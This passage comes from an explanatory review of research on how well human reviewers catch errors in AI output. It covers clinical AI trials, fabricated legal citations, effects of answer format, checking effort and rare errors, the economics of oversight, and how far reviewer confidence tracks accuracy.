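A less alarming explanation is that the figures may show a reluctance to change course more than an attraction to bad advice. When the researchers reviewed the harmful recommendations that the panel had rated as major concerns, they found that only a minority involved the AI proposing something dangerous. More often, the AI had failed to object to a wrong test or treatment already in the clinician's notes. A clinician could follow this kind of advice by leaving the notes alone, whereas following helpful advice meant changing the plan in the middle of a busy consultation. The figures also fit what Berger and colleagues found in other settings, where people had often made the AI's mistake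 before they saw its answer.

The same research group then ran a randomised trial in these clinics in 2025, with a version of the tool that gave its advice automatically. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool. Reviewers found that officers with the tool more often recorded an appropriate diagnosis and treatment plan. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients seen by officers with the tool and 2.0% of patients seen by officers without it. After adjusting for differences between officers and clinics, the researchers estimated that treatment failure was less likely with the tool, but the difference could be due to chance.

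A panel also reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most urgent alerts and rated 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed 19.5% of the 1,000 alerts fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all, and the panel judged 716 of these decisions unjustified. At most 42 of the unjustified decisions concerned bad alerts, so at least 674 concerned acceptable ones. In this sample, the officers therefore relied on the tool too little much more often than too much. More suspicion of the tool might have stopped a few bad alerts, but it might also have led the officers to neglect even more good ones.

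### When experts disagree about what an error is

The Kenyan figures depend on a panel's opinion of which advice was harmful. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that many of the recommendations rated as major concerns were matters of judgement, and that one panel member contributed 10 of the 37.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how far clinicians agree when reviewing AI decisions. They replayed real hospital admissions to AI systems one stage at a time. At each stage the AI had to decide on tests, treatment and whether the patient could go home, using only the information available by then. A separate AI model picked out the first decision in each case that it judged wrong. In a pilot study, ten people with clinical backgrounds reviewed the same 50 of these decisions.

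The researchers measured agreement with a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that luck would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the share of pairs of reviewers who gave the same answer. A kappa of 1 means that reviewers always agreed, and 0 means that they agreed no more than people who answer at random. Kappa was 0.28 on whether a decision contained any error, 0.16 on whether it could cause moderate or severe harm, and 0.04 on whether it was clinically unacceptable.

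If two reviewers each say "error" half of the time, they would agree on 50% of decisions by chance, and a kappa of 0.28 means that they actually agree on 64%. But kappa can also be low when people mostly agree. If each reviewer says "error" 90% of the time, they would agree on 82% of decisions by chance, and the same kappa means that they actually agree on 87%. The second case could apply here, since the AI judge had picked all 50 decisions because they seemed wrong.

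The main part of the study suggests that the disagreement is real, at least between clinicians and the AI judge. Three reviewers examined each of 150 decisions that the judge had flagged, and senior physicians settled the cases where the reviewers differed widely. They confirmed an error in only 84 of the 150. If a study used the AI judge's verdicts as its answer key, a clinician who accepted the other 66 decisions would be counted as missing 66 errors.

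The reviewers' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, was 0.63 on whether the final diagnosis was acceptable, but only 0.28 on the quality of the decisions along the way and 0.23 on their potential harm. Catch rates are therefore most trustworthy for errors that can be checked definitively, such as a citation to a court case that does not exist. Experimenters can avoid such disagreement by planting only errors that experts agree on, as Dong and colleagues tried to do, but the results then apply only to clear-cut mistakes.

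Chen and colleagues also tested what happens after someone rejects an AI decision. When they told the AI only that its decision was not accepted and that it should reconsider, it fixed the error in 24.8% of cases. This made almost no difference, because the error disappeared at the next stage in 24.0% of cases with no feedback. When the feedback explained what was wrong and what to do instead, the AI fixed 73.6% of errors. However, new and potentially unsafe problems followed 30.2% of these detailed corrections, compared with 19.7% of the bare rejections. An AI model had drafted the corrections, so a doctor's own corrections might work better or worse. The results still suggest that a reviewer who sends a faulty answer back should explain why, and should check the new answer as carefully as the first.

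### Errors that reached courts and readers

Lawyers make a useful test case because anyone can check whether a cited judgment exists, yet invented citations keep turning up in court. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* reports on a database of court cases involving AI errors, kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris. By about the middle of 2026, it listed more than 1,400 cases from three years. Its growth had seemed exponential in late 2025 but had since settled at 350 to 400 new decisions a quarter. Not all of the errors were made by professionals, since the database includes people who represented themselves.

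The database leaves out errors that lawyers caught before filing, so it can't be used to measure how well they check. Suppose it lists 400 filings with invented citations from one quarter. Lawyers could have started with 800 drafts containing such citations and caught half of them, or started with 40,000 and caught 99%. The database also leaves out invented citations that neither the opposing side nor the judge noticed.

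The levelling-off is just as hard to interpret. Lawyers may have become more careful, AI tools may invent fewer cases, or judges may have stopped writing about every instance. If more lawyers are using AI each quarter, a steady number of incidents would mean that a smaller share of AI-assisted filings goes wrong.

Incidents in publishing have the same limitation and are harder to count, because no court records them. *The Future of Truth*, a book about AI's effects on public discourse, contained more than half a dozen quotations that AI had made up or misattributed, as its author acknowledged in May 2026. Earlier that year, a reporter who covered AI lost his job over invented quotations in an article about an AI agent, according to Axios. Scientific American reports that uncaught AI errors have also embarrassed software developers, academic researchers and government consultants.

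Still, ignorance that AI makes things up can't explain these cases. The book's author and the reporter both wrote about AI for a living, so they must have known. A lawyer whom the Alabama Supreme Court penalised in April 2026 must have known too. After learning that he had cited an invented precedent, he promised that it would not happen again, then cited more nonexistent cases in the next sentence.

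According to Axios's summary of a March 2026 study, the main reason service workers didn't validate AI-generated content was that no one was paying attention to the errors. This fits the experiments in which people relied less on bad advice once they were told after each question whether they had been right. If neither managers nor customers react to mistakes, workers gain nothing by checking and never find out which errors they missed.

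Lawyers do not have that excuse, because their opponents have a strong reason to look for mistakes and judges can punish lawyers who make them. But a lawyer who skips checking is certain to save time right away, and will be penalized only if someone finds the error, often weeks after the filing.

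## What makes an error easy or hard to catch?

Reviewers seem to miss more errors when an answer is presented as a chat, when checking it takes a lot of work, when the AI is rarely wrong, and when they have had good results from it before. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study also caught large errors more often than small ones. These results may not fully apply to chatbot replies, because the evidence on chat comes from text that researchers presented as an AI's answer, the best evidence on effort comes from mazes, and most of the evidence on rare errors comes from people searching images for objects or tumours.

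### Length

In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 of GPT-5's answers to questions from a critical-thinking test. Each answer consisted of a short analysis and a yes-or-no conclusion. In seven of them, the researchers planted an error in the conclusion but left the analysis unchanged, so the conclusion contradicted it.

Friedman and colleagues sorted the answers, which ran from 42 to 150 words, into short, medium and long groups. They estimated that participants caught 25% of the wrong answers in the short group, 54% in the medium and 31% in the long. False-alarm rates were between 19% and 29%. These rates give a d′ slightly below zero for short answers, about 1.0 for medium ones and about 0.3 for long ones.

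Friedman and colleagues have little evidence for their suggestion that medium length may be a "sweet spot" and that designers should keep AI answers from running long. The researchers used whatever lengths GPT-5 produced, so each group contained different questions. With only seven wrong answers across the three groups, one easy question could explain much of the gap between groups. The 95% confidence intervals also overlap, at 13% to 42% for short answers and 36% to 71% for medium ones.

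People missed many errors that they could have found without any outside knowledge. Some participants noticed that the conclusion didn't follow from the reasoning, and one described "a switch at the end". Others may have seen the contradiction but called the answer correct because they agreed with its reasoning.

### Chat or plain text

*Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT* (Anderl, Klein and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments in which a total of 1,222 people received the same short texts in different forms. Some read a page that looked like an online encyclopedia, some watched a recording of a chatbot typing out the text, and some heard a voice assistant speak it. Half of the texts were accurate, and the rest contained false facts or contradictions, such as advice to make loud noises near a wolf so that it would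 not notice you.

Participants rated how credible each text was, and the researchers measured how much lower they rated the faulty texts than the accurate ones. A large gap means that people could tell them apart. The gap was smaller for the voice assistant than for the encyclopedia page in both experiments. It was also smaller for the chatbot in the second experiment (p = 0.03), but the difference in the first could easily be due to chance (p = 0.21). Anderl and colleagues write in their summary that people did worse with both chat and voice, which overstates the evidence on chat.

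Participants found the same statements more credible when they came from a chatbot or voice assistant than from an online encyclopedia, even though they said they generally trusted online encyclopedias more. Brand names made no measurable difference, so the effect does not seem to depend on what people think of ChatGPT or Wikipedia.

*Trusting health information from large language models, online articles, and discussion forums* (Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, 2026), a newer experiment, found a clearer disadvantage for chat. In it, 405 people in Poland rated the credibility of two true and two false health texts from 1 to 5. Each person saw the texts as an online article, a ChatGPT conversation or forum posts.

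| Format | True texts | False texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online article | 3.17 | 2.17 | 0.99 |
| ChatGPT conversation | 3.09 | 2.56 | 0.53 |
| Discussion forum | 3.20 | 2.83 | 0.37 |

The format changed the ratings of false texts but had no measurable effect on the ratings of true ones. People who saw a chat were therefore worse at telling true from false, rather than just more willing to believe everything. Yazan and colleagues' warm, flattering chatbot may have had a different effect, because it seemed to increase agreement with both right and wrong answers.

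The forum posts raised ratings of false claims even more than the chat did, so other sources besides AI can benefit from a conversational format. The formats also differed in other ways, since the article had a photograph and the forum showed a username that suggested medical expertise. The experiment used only two false claims, one promoting urine therapy and the other denying that most people with high blood pressure need medication, so the size of the effect could differ for other topics. Even in the chat format, the average rating of the false texts was below the midpoint of the scale.

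Participants in both studies looked at finished conversations and could not ask their own questions. Anderl and colleagues expect real conversations to have a stronger effect because they feel more like dealing with a person, but their experiments did not test this.

### The effort of checking

Reviewers who could find an error may still accept the AI's answer because checking it seems like too much effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that over-reliance often results from this kind of choice and is not an unavoidable bias. In their account, people weigh the benefits of engaging with a task against the effort, largely without being aware of it.

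A simple version of the benefit is

expected gain from checking = chance that the answer is wrong × chance that the check reveals the error × what catching the error saves.

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time, a check reveals half of its errors, and each caught error saves an hour later, then checking saves an average of 3 minutes per answer (0.10 × 0.5 × 60). The check is worth doing if it takes two minutes, but not if it takes ten.

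Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account with mazes. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, and a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one. Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line, which ran through a wall whenever the AI was wrong.

Larger mazes take more effort to check. When people saw only the AI's suggested exit, they accepted wrong exits more often in mazes of 25 by 25 squares than in mazes of 10 by 10. Highlighting the route made no clear difference at either size. In mazes of 50 by 50, which are slow to solve alone, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. They were also more accurate overall, so they had not simply become more suspicious of every answer.

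The benefit of seeing the route depended on how easy it was to read. When the researchers wrote it out as a list of directions ("left, up, right"), people accepted as many wrong exits as those who saw no route. When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. The researchers also paid 114 people 1 cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and these people accepted fewer wrong exits at the higher rate.

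These results are good evidence that effort and reward affect over-reliance, at least in a task where anyone who looks closely can see the mistake. They are weaker evidence that explanations from a real chatbot help, because a chatbot's explanation can contain the same false claim as its answer.

Outside the maze, people's behaviour only partly fits the account. Pay and feedback together doubled the catch rate in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, as the account predicts, but the time limit had no clear effect on how often people rejected wrong advice. In Yazan and colleagues' experiment, most people checked either every answer or none, which looks more like a habit than a separate decision about each question. However, people who decided question by question might do the same if every question seemed equally important and equally easy to look up.

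Making a check quicker can encourage people to do it, but doesn't guarantee that they find more errors, because they still have to recognise a mistake when they see it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to verify the work of AI agents. When participants were given a long log of the agent's steps, they missed small errors that had a real effect on the result. The researchers then designed a display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

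### Rare errors

If the AI in the earlier example were wrong 1% of the time instead of 10%, the expected gain from a check would fall from 3 minutes to 18 seconds. People might then reasonably stop checking. But people also miss rare items more often than common ones even when searching is their whole task.

In the standard experiment, *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), participants looked for tools among other objects on a cluttered background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that other researchers have since found the same pattern in searches for road hazards, skin lesions and items in baggage.

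Professionals also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the cases had cancer. *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases* reports that radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of them in the later session. Because the images were the same, their difficulty can't explain the gap, but other differences between a special reading session and a working day may account for some of it. Newly trained airport screeners also miss rare targets (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013, *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*).

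People may miss a particular kind of error because it is rare, even when errors in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players searched for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A lawyer who has learned to look for invented cases might likewise miss an AI summary that reverses what a real case decided.

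Researchers disagree about why people miss more targets when targets are rare. Early work pointed to a shift in the criterion. When targets are rare, "nothing there" is nearly always the right answer, so people need stronger evidence before they report a target. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a newer account, in which people's attention drifts more often when there is seldom anything to find. The effect has proved hard to reduce, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*.

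All of these tasks involve looking at images, which is different from reading an AI's answer for mistakes. The closest test with text used email. In *Hacking The Human*, participants handled 300 messages in a simulated office job, and 1%, 5% or 20% of the messages were cyberattacks. Attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. This suggests that the effect extends to reading, although each participant at that rate received only three attacks. A direct test would have people check AI answers and vary only how often the answers were wrong.

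### When the AI makes a tenth as many errors

If people miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer, a more accurate AI might not bring the improvement that its users expect. The number of errors that get past a reviewer is

missed errors = number of answers × error rate × (1 − catch rate).

In a test by Wolfe and colleagues that mixed targets of different rarity, people missed 25% of the targets that appeared 10% of the time and 52% of those that appeared 1% of the time. If reviewers of AI answers missed errors at roughly the same rates, they would miss 25 of the 100 errors in a set of 1,000 answers with a 10% error rate. With a 1% error rate, they would miss about 5 of the 10 errors. The AI would make a tenth as many errors, but the number missed would fall only to about a fifth.

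If an AI improves from 100 errors per 1,000 answers to 10, reviewers will miss fewer errors in total unless the share they miss rises at least tenfold. That is possible only if they were missing 10% or less to begin with, and most reviewers in the experiments on AI answers missed far more. The experts in Dong and colleagues' study, for example, caught 44% of errors. If reviewers with that catch rate stopped checking altogether when the AI improved, missed errors would still fall from 56 to 10 per 1,000 answers.

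Very careful reviewers have more to lose. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out how long a person should spend checking if they want to minimise the total time that a task costs, including the time needed to deal with missed errors later. In this model, the chance of finding an error rises with the time spent looking, but each extra minute adds less than the one before:

catch rate = 1 − e^(−V/κ),

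where V is the time spent checking and κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there. An error costs R minutes to repair if the person finds it and c minutes if it gets through.

The person should keep checking until another minute of checking saves less than a minute of expected trouble. At that point, the share of all answers that contain a missed error is κ/(c − R). This share doesn't depend on the AI's error rate, as long as the AI is wrong often enough to be worth checking, so a more accurate AI saves the person time but doesn't reduce the number of errors they miss.

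Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, R at 10 minutes and c at 600 minutes, which makes the share about 0.85%. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, the person should check each answer for about 12 minutes and will catch 92% of the errors. If it is wrong 1% of the time, they should check for less than a minute and will catch 15%. In both cases, about 8.5 errors per 1,000 answers get through. Below an error rate of 0.85%, checking is no longer worth the time, and further improvements in the AI do reduce missed errors.

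| Assumption about reviewers | Missed per 1,000 answers when the AI is wrong 10% of the time | Missed per 1,000 answers when it is wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate falls from 75% to 48%, as in Wolfe and colleagues' test | 25 | 5 |
| Catch rate falls from 44% to zero | 56 | 10 |
| Catch rate falls from 92% to 15%, as in Lijo's model | 8.5 | 8.5 |

In Lijo's model, the number of missed errors stays the same as the AI improves, but this depends on the formula for the catch rate. With other formulas, the number rises or falls. The model also assumes that the person knows the AI's error rate and cares as much about later trouble from missed errors as about their own time, though many employees have little reason to care that much.

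All three calculations assume 1,000 answers. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that failures increase if the volume of AI output grows faster than the error rate falls. At the catch rates in Wolfe and colleagues' test, an organisation would miss more errors than before if it used the better AI for more than about five times as many answers.

### The price of keeping someone alert

An employer could try to keep the catch rate up by paying people to stay alert. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon find that this becomes more expensive as the AI gets better. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox, according to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*.

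When AI errors are rarer, it can be more expensive to motivate reviewers to check for them, as a simplified example shows. Suppose checking an answer takes effort that a reviewer values at $1 and always reveals any error. The employer cannot see whether the reviewer is really checking, so it pays only for answers that turn out to be right. If the AI is wrong 10% of the time, a reviewer who approves everything still gets paid for 90% of the answers. Checking adds payment for only the other 10%, so the employer has to pay at least $10 per answer to make the effort worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the minimum is $100.

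In this example, the employer could avoid the problem by paying for each error caught. Rewards of $10 per error in the first case and $100 in the second would each cost an average of $1 per answer. But someone would have to confirm that each reported error was real, and reviewers would have to accept long stretches without a reward.

Bastani and Cachon conclude that a company may rationally delay adopting a better AI, choose a less reliable one that keeps people engaged, or drop the human check and accept occasional failures. They also find that it helps if an AI is predictably good at some tasks and predictably bad at others, because people can then concentrate on the tasks where it is likely to fail. In the formal model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, people put in less effort as the AI improves, so a better AI can lead to worse combined results.

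These economic arguments are about how rewards motivate reviewers. Some reviewers check answers because they take professional pride in their work or fear being sued, and the rewards needed to keep them vigilant may rise more slowly. The many false citations in court filings suggest that such motives are not always enough.

### A good record

People's experience with a system can also affect how closely they check it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the psychologist Spatola (2026) describes his own research, which found that people came to rely more over time on AI systems that gave them direct answers than on systems that helped them think a problem through. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors.

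Spatola's finding is about AI assistance, so it applies more directly here than the results on mazes or mammograms. But his article gives no catch rates, which makes it hard to tell how large the effect is. The effect of a good record is also hard to separate from the effect of rare errors, because an AI usually earns people's trust by seldom being wrong.

An AI's good record probably matters most when people can see it. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, a model that had always been right was more persuasive than one that had always been wrong, but only when people got feedback. Users who never learn whether an AI's answers were correct may still come to rely on it, perhaps because it is convenient or sounds competent.

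Trust based on a good record does the most damage when the AI is then used for work it does badly. In Lijo's example, a person believes the AI is wrong 1% of the time when the true figure is 10%. They check for less than a minute instead of 12, so about 85 errors per 1,000 answers get through instead of 8.5. They appear to save about 12 minutes per task, but they end up 33.5 minutes worse off once the extra errors are counted. Overestimating the error rate by the same factor of ten would add only about 7 minutes of unnecessary checking per task.

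Lijo tested this prediction on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer checked short briefs against company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts' error rate was a tenth of the true rate, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and missed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs. When it had the true error rate, it missed none.

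## Does a reviewer's confidence show whether the reviewer is right?

A reviewer's confidence is only a weak sign that the reviewer is right. When people solved logic problems with ChatGPT's help, their average confidence was 86 out of 100 on the problems they got right and 83 on those they got wrong. Wrong advice can also make people much more confident. In an experiment with questions about films, average confidence was 30 among people working alone and 76 among people who could consult an AI that was nearly always wrong.

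If reviewers usually felt unsure when they made mistakes, an employer could save money by getting second opinions only on the verdicts that reviewers doubted. The employer would need to ask how confident reviewers were in each verdict, because almost everyone thinks they can judge AI answers in general. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 95% of people were at least somewhat confident that they could evaluate the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, and 45% were quite or extremely confident.

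### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. Someone who says "80% sure" about many verdicts is well calibrated if 80% of those verdicts are right. Discrimination is how much more confident people are when they are right than when they are wrong.

Suppose two reviewers each judge 100 AI answers and get 80 verdicts right. The first says "80% sure" every time. The second says "70% sure" about the 80 right verdicts and "55% sure" about the 20 wrong ones. The first reviewer is perfectly calibrated, but a supervisor with time to recheck only 20 of that reviewer's verdicts would have to pick them at random and would find about 4 of the 20 mistakes. The supervisor could find all 20 of the second reviewer's mistakes by rechecking the least confident verdicts, even though that reviewer is badly calibrated.

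Discrimination therefore matters more for choosing which verdicts to recheck. Calibration helps in deciding how many to recheck, because a supervisor can weigh the risk of an error against the effort of a second look only if "95% sure" means a 5% chance of error. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (2026) draws the same distinction for confidence scores that AI models give. Poor calibration leads users to misread a score, while a score with no discrimination doesn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

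Differences in calibration can also mislead a supervisor who compares several reviewers. If one reviewer is right 95% of the time but always says "70% sure", and another is right 60% of the time but always says "90% sure", a supervisor who rechecks the least confident verdicts will recheck the more accurate reviewer's work.

A common measure of discrimination is the AUC, short for "area under the curve". It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. In the example, the first reviewer's AUC is 0.5 and the second's is 1.

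If reviewers' confidence comes from the same impression as their verdict, those who are bad at spotting errors can't have very informative confidence either. In the simplest signal-detection model, with equal numbers of right and wrong AI answers and no leaning towards either verdict, the confidence of a reviewer with a d′ of 0.3, as in the used-car experiment, can reach an AUC of at most about 0.55. With a d′ of 1.2, as among Shaw and Nave's puzzle-solvers with pay and feedback, the limit is about 0.69.

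### Slightly surer when right

In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave people 20 logical reasoning problems from the US law school admission test. Participants rated their confidence after each problem, from "unsure" to "certain", and at the end estimated how many they had solved. The second of two experiments had 452 participants, and those in the AI group had to send ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least one message per problem. The researchers promised both groups a bonus for estimating their scores accurately.

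| | With ChatGPT | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 20 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Participants' own estimate | 17.1 | 13.6 |
| Average confidence when right | 86.0 | 77.6 |
| Average confidence when wrong | 82.6 | 73.0 |
| Average AUC | 0.62 | 0.61 |

Both groups in the second experiment overestimated their scores by nearly four problems, so it doesn't support the title of the university's news release, *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*. The evidence that AI makes overestimation worse comes from the first experiment, in which 246 people with ChatGPT solved 13.0 problems and thought they had solved 16.5. Fernandes and colleagues compared them with people who had worked without AI in an earlier study by other researchers and had overestimated themselves less. The second experiment is a fairer comparison because both groups took part in the same study and had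 the same reason to estimate carefully. It suggests that ChatGPT raised people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about the same amount.

In both groups, confidence was poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a third of a reviewer's verdicts are wrong, and the confidence ratings for right and wrong verdicts form two bell curves with an AUC of 0.62. A supervisor who rechecks the least confident fifth of the verdicts will find about 28% of the mistakes, compared with 20% for a fifth chosen at random. That gain is an average, and for 49 of the 245 people who used ChatGPT, confidence did no better than chance.

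Confidence was also a poor guide to whose work needed a second look. Among people with ChatGPT, average confidence had a correlation of 0.28 with the number of problems solved, so it accounted for only about 8% of the variation in scores. People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly overestimated their scores more, and their confidence was slightly worse at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones, although these correlations were small too.

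A later experiment with 704 people, *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), likewise found no clear effect of AI on how well people's confidence separated their right answers from their wrong ones. The average AUC, which measures this, was 0.70 with an ordinary AI assistant and 0.75 without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Participants in every group underestimated their test scores, so people don't always overrate themselves after using AI.

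### Wrong advice and the option to decline

A reviewer who isn't sure can sometimes say so instead of giving a verdict. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro tested whether AI advice changes how often people do this, in five experiments with 3,132 people in total (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*). They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose such details because language models learn mostly from text and tend to make up details that few people have written about. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was wrong almost every time.

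Participants could always decline to answer. In Study 1a, those with AI access could send each question to the live model, but it failed to reply to about 10% of requests, so the later experiments used recorded answers from the same model. Participants chose whether to see the advice in every experiment except Study 4, where it appeared automatically. In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

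| Experiment | Pay and penalty | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | No | 35.7% | 6.4% | – | – |
| Study 1b | No | 43.6% | 2.6% | – | – |
| Study 2 | No | 17.3% | 1.4% | 27.6% | 10.0% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21.1% | 1.8% | 33.4% | 17.3% |
| Study 3 | No | 31.7% | 1.7% | 27.8% | 10.5% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 40.7% | 7.8% | 26.9% | 16.0% |
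| Study 4 | No | 34.5% | 1.2% | 27.1% | 7.2% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39.3% | 7.1% | 27.1% | 14.3% |

Across the groups without pay in Studies 2 to 4, people answered 27.5% of the questions correctly on their own and 9.2% with AI access. That is about two thirds fewer right answers, so AI access replaced many right answers with wrong ones, in addition to leading people to guess when they would otherwise have declined to answer.

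Many people probably copied the advice. Of the 18 recorded answers, one (a green turtle) is on the researchers' list of acceptable answers, and another (a white uniform with dark blue trim) partly matches it. Someone who copied all 18 would score roughly 6% to 11%, about what the unpaid groups with AI scored.

Only Study 2 measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without pay, average confidence was 29.6 for people working alone and 75.9 for people with AI access. With pay and penalties, the figures were 37.7 and 73.5. Confidence was about 2.6 times as high with AI in the unpaid groups and 1.9 times as high in the paid ones. This explains why the paper's summary describes confidence as nearly doubling, while Capraro told IBM Think it rose by a factor of 2.5.

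If the confidence scale is read as a percentage, people working alone without pay were well calibrated on average, with confidence of 29.6 and accuracy of 27.6%. With AI, their confidence was about 66 points higher than their accuracy. The paper reports only average confidence, so it doesn't show whether people were less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones.

Pay and penalties helped a little. People with AI access asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in Study 2, and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in Study 3. Their accuracy rose by 5 to 7 points in all three experiments with pay. They also declined about 6 points more often in Studies 3 and 4, though not in Study 2. Their confidence barely changed, even though more of their answers were right.

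They still answered far too often. When a wrong answer costs as much as a right one earns, people should decline whenever they have less than a 50% chance of being right. At the rates in Study 3, people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, while people without it lost about 3 cents. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that pay would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no sign that it did, and people declined much less often with AI whether or not money was at stake.

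Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible reliance on a good tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But participants had little way of knowing that the researchers had picked questions the AI would fail. Whether reliance is sensible depends on what people have reason to expect, and a confidence of 76 would be about right for an AI that is correct three quarters of the time. Three newer models the researchers tried, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, often answered correctly, although all three failed the hardest question. The gains from pay do suggest that some people could have been more careful.

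The experiments therefore show how much confidence can rise when an AI is wrong, but not how well confidence matches accuracy when an AI is usually right. People might decline just as rarely with a reliable AI, and rightly so. No group received the same wrong answers from a person or a website, so the effect may not be specific to AI. Earlier research that Marcoccia and colleagues cite found that searching the internet also leads people to overrate how well they can explain things.

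### Longer answers and surer wording

The way an AI's answer is written can affect a reviewer's confidence if they read it before forming an opinion. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the probability that a model's answers were right. Each person judged 40 answers to either trivia questions or multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o mini, which are now well out of date.

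People rated how likely the AI's answer was to be right, not how confident they were in their own verdict, so a rating of 5% meant they were confident the answer was wrong. The AUC here measures how well people told right AI answers from wrong ones, as d′ does. It was between 0.59 and 0.60 for all three models, equivalent to a d′ of 0.3 to 0.4.

The models' probabilities were a better guide to whether an answer was right than their written explanations. The researchers could read the probability that a model assigned to its chosen answer or, for trivia, to the statement that its answer was true. These probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants saw only the explanations, which by default sounded more certain than the probabilities justified.

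People also overestimated the models' accuracy, but the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who expected ordinary questions would have overestimated the models' accuracy on this set even if they had a fair idea of how accurate the models usually were.

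In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model sounded. Long explanations, typically of 64 to 115 words, made people more confident in the answer than short ones of 24 to 34 words, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and how sure it was. This is better evidence on length than Friedman and colleagues' comparison of short, medium and long answers, because Steyvers and colleagues showed the same questions with explanations of different lengths.

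How sure the model sounded strongly affected people's confidence. To see whether this could be useful, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence, such as "I am not sure" when its confidence was low. In this subset, people's ratings were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate, because they could recognise that an answer was doubtful without knowing which one was right. The information would be more useful to a reviewer who can pass a doubtful answer to an expert.

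People who thought they knew a subject well were no better at judging the AI's answers on it. For GPT-3.5, the AUC was 0.60 for people with higher self-rated knowledge and 0.58 for the rest, with no good evidence of a real difference. Employers may therefore gain little by choosing reviewers by self-rated knowledge, at least among people without specialist training.

### When stated confidence is usable

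It is reasonable to recheck an answer when the reviewer has low confidence in it, but high confidence is a poor reason to skip the check because people who are misled by AI advice can be either unsure or confident. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two questions that unaided raters got right and raters with AI help got wrong. On one question, the raters with AI help reported only 25% to 50% confidence, while on the other some reported 100%.

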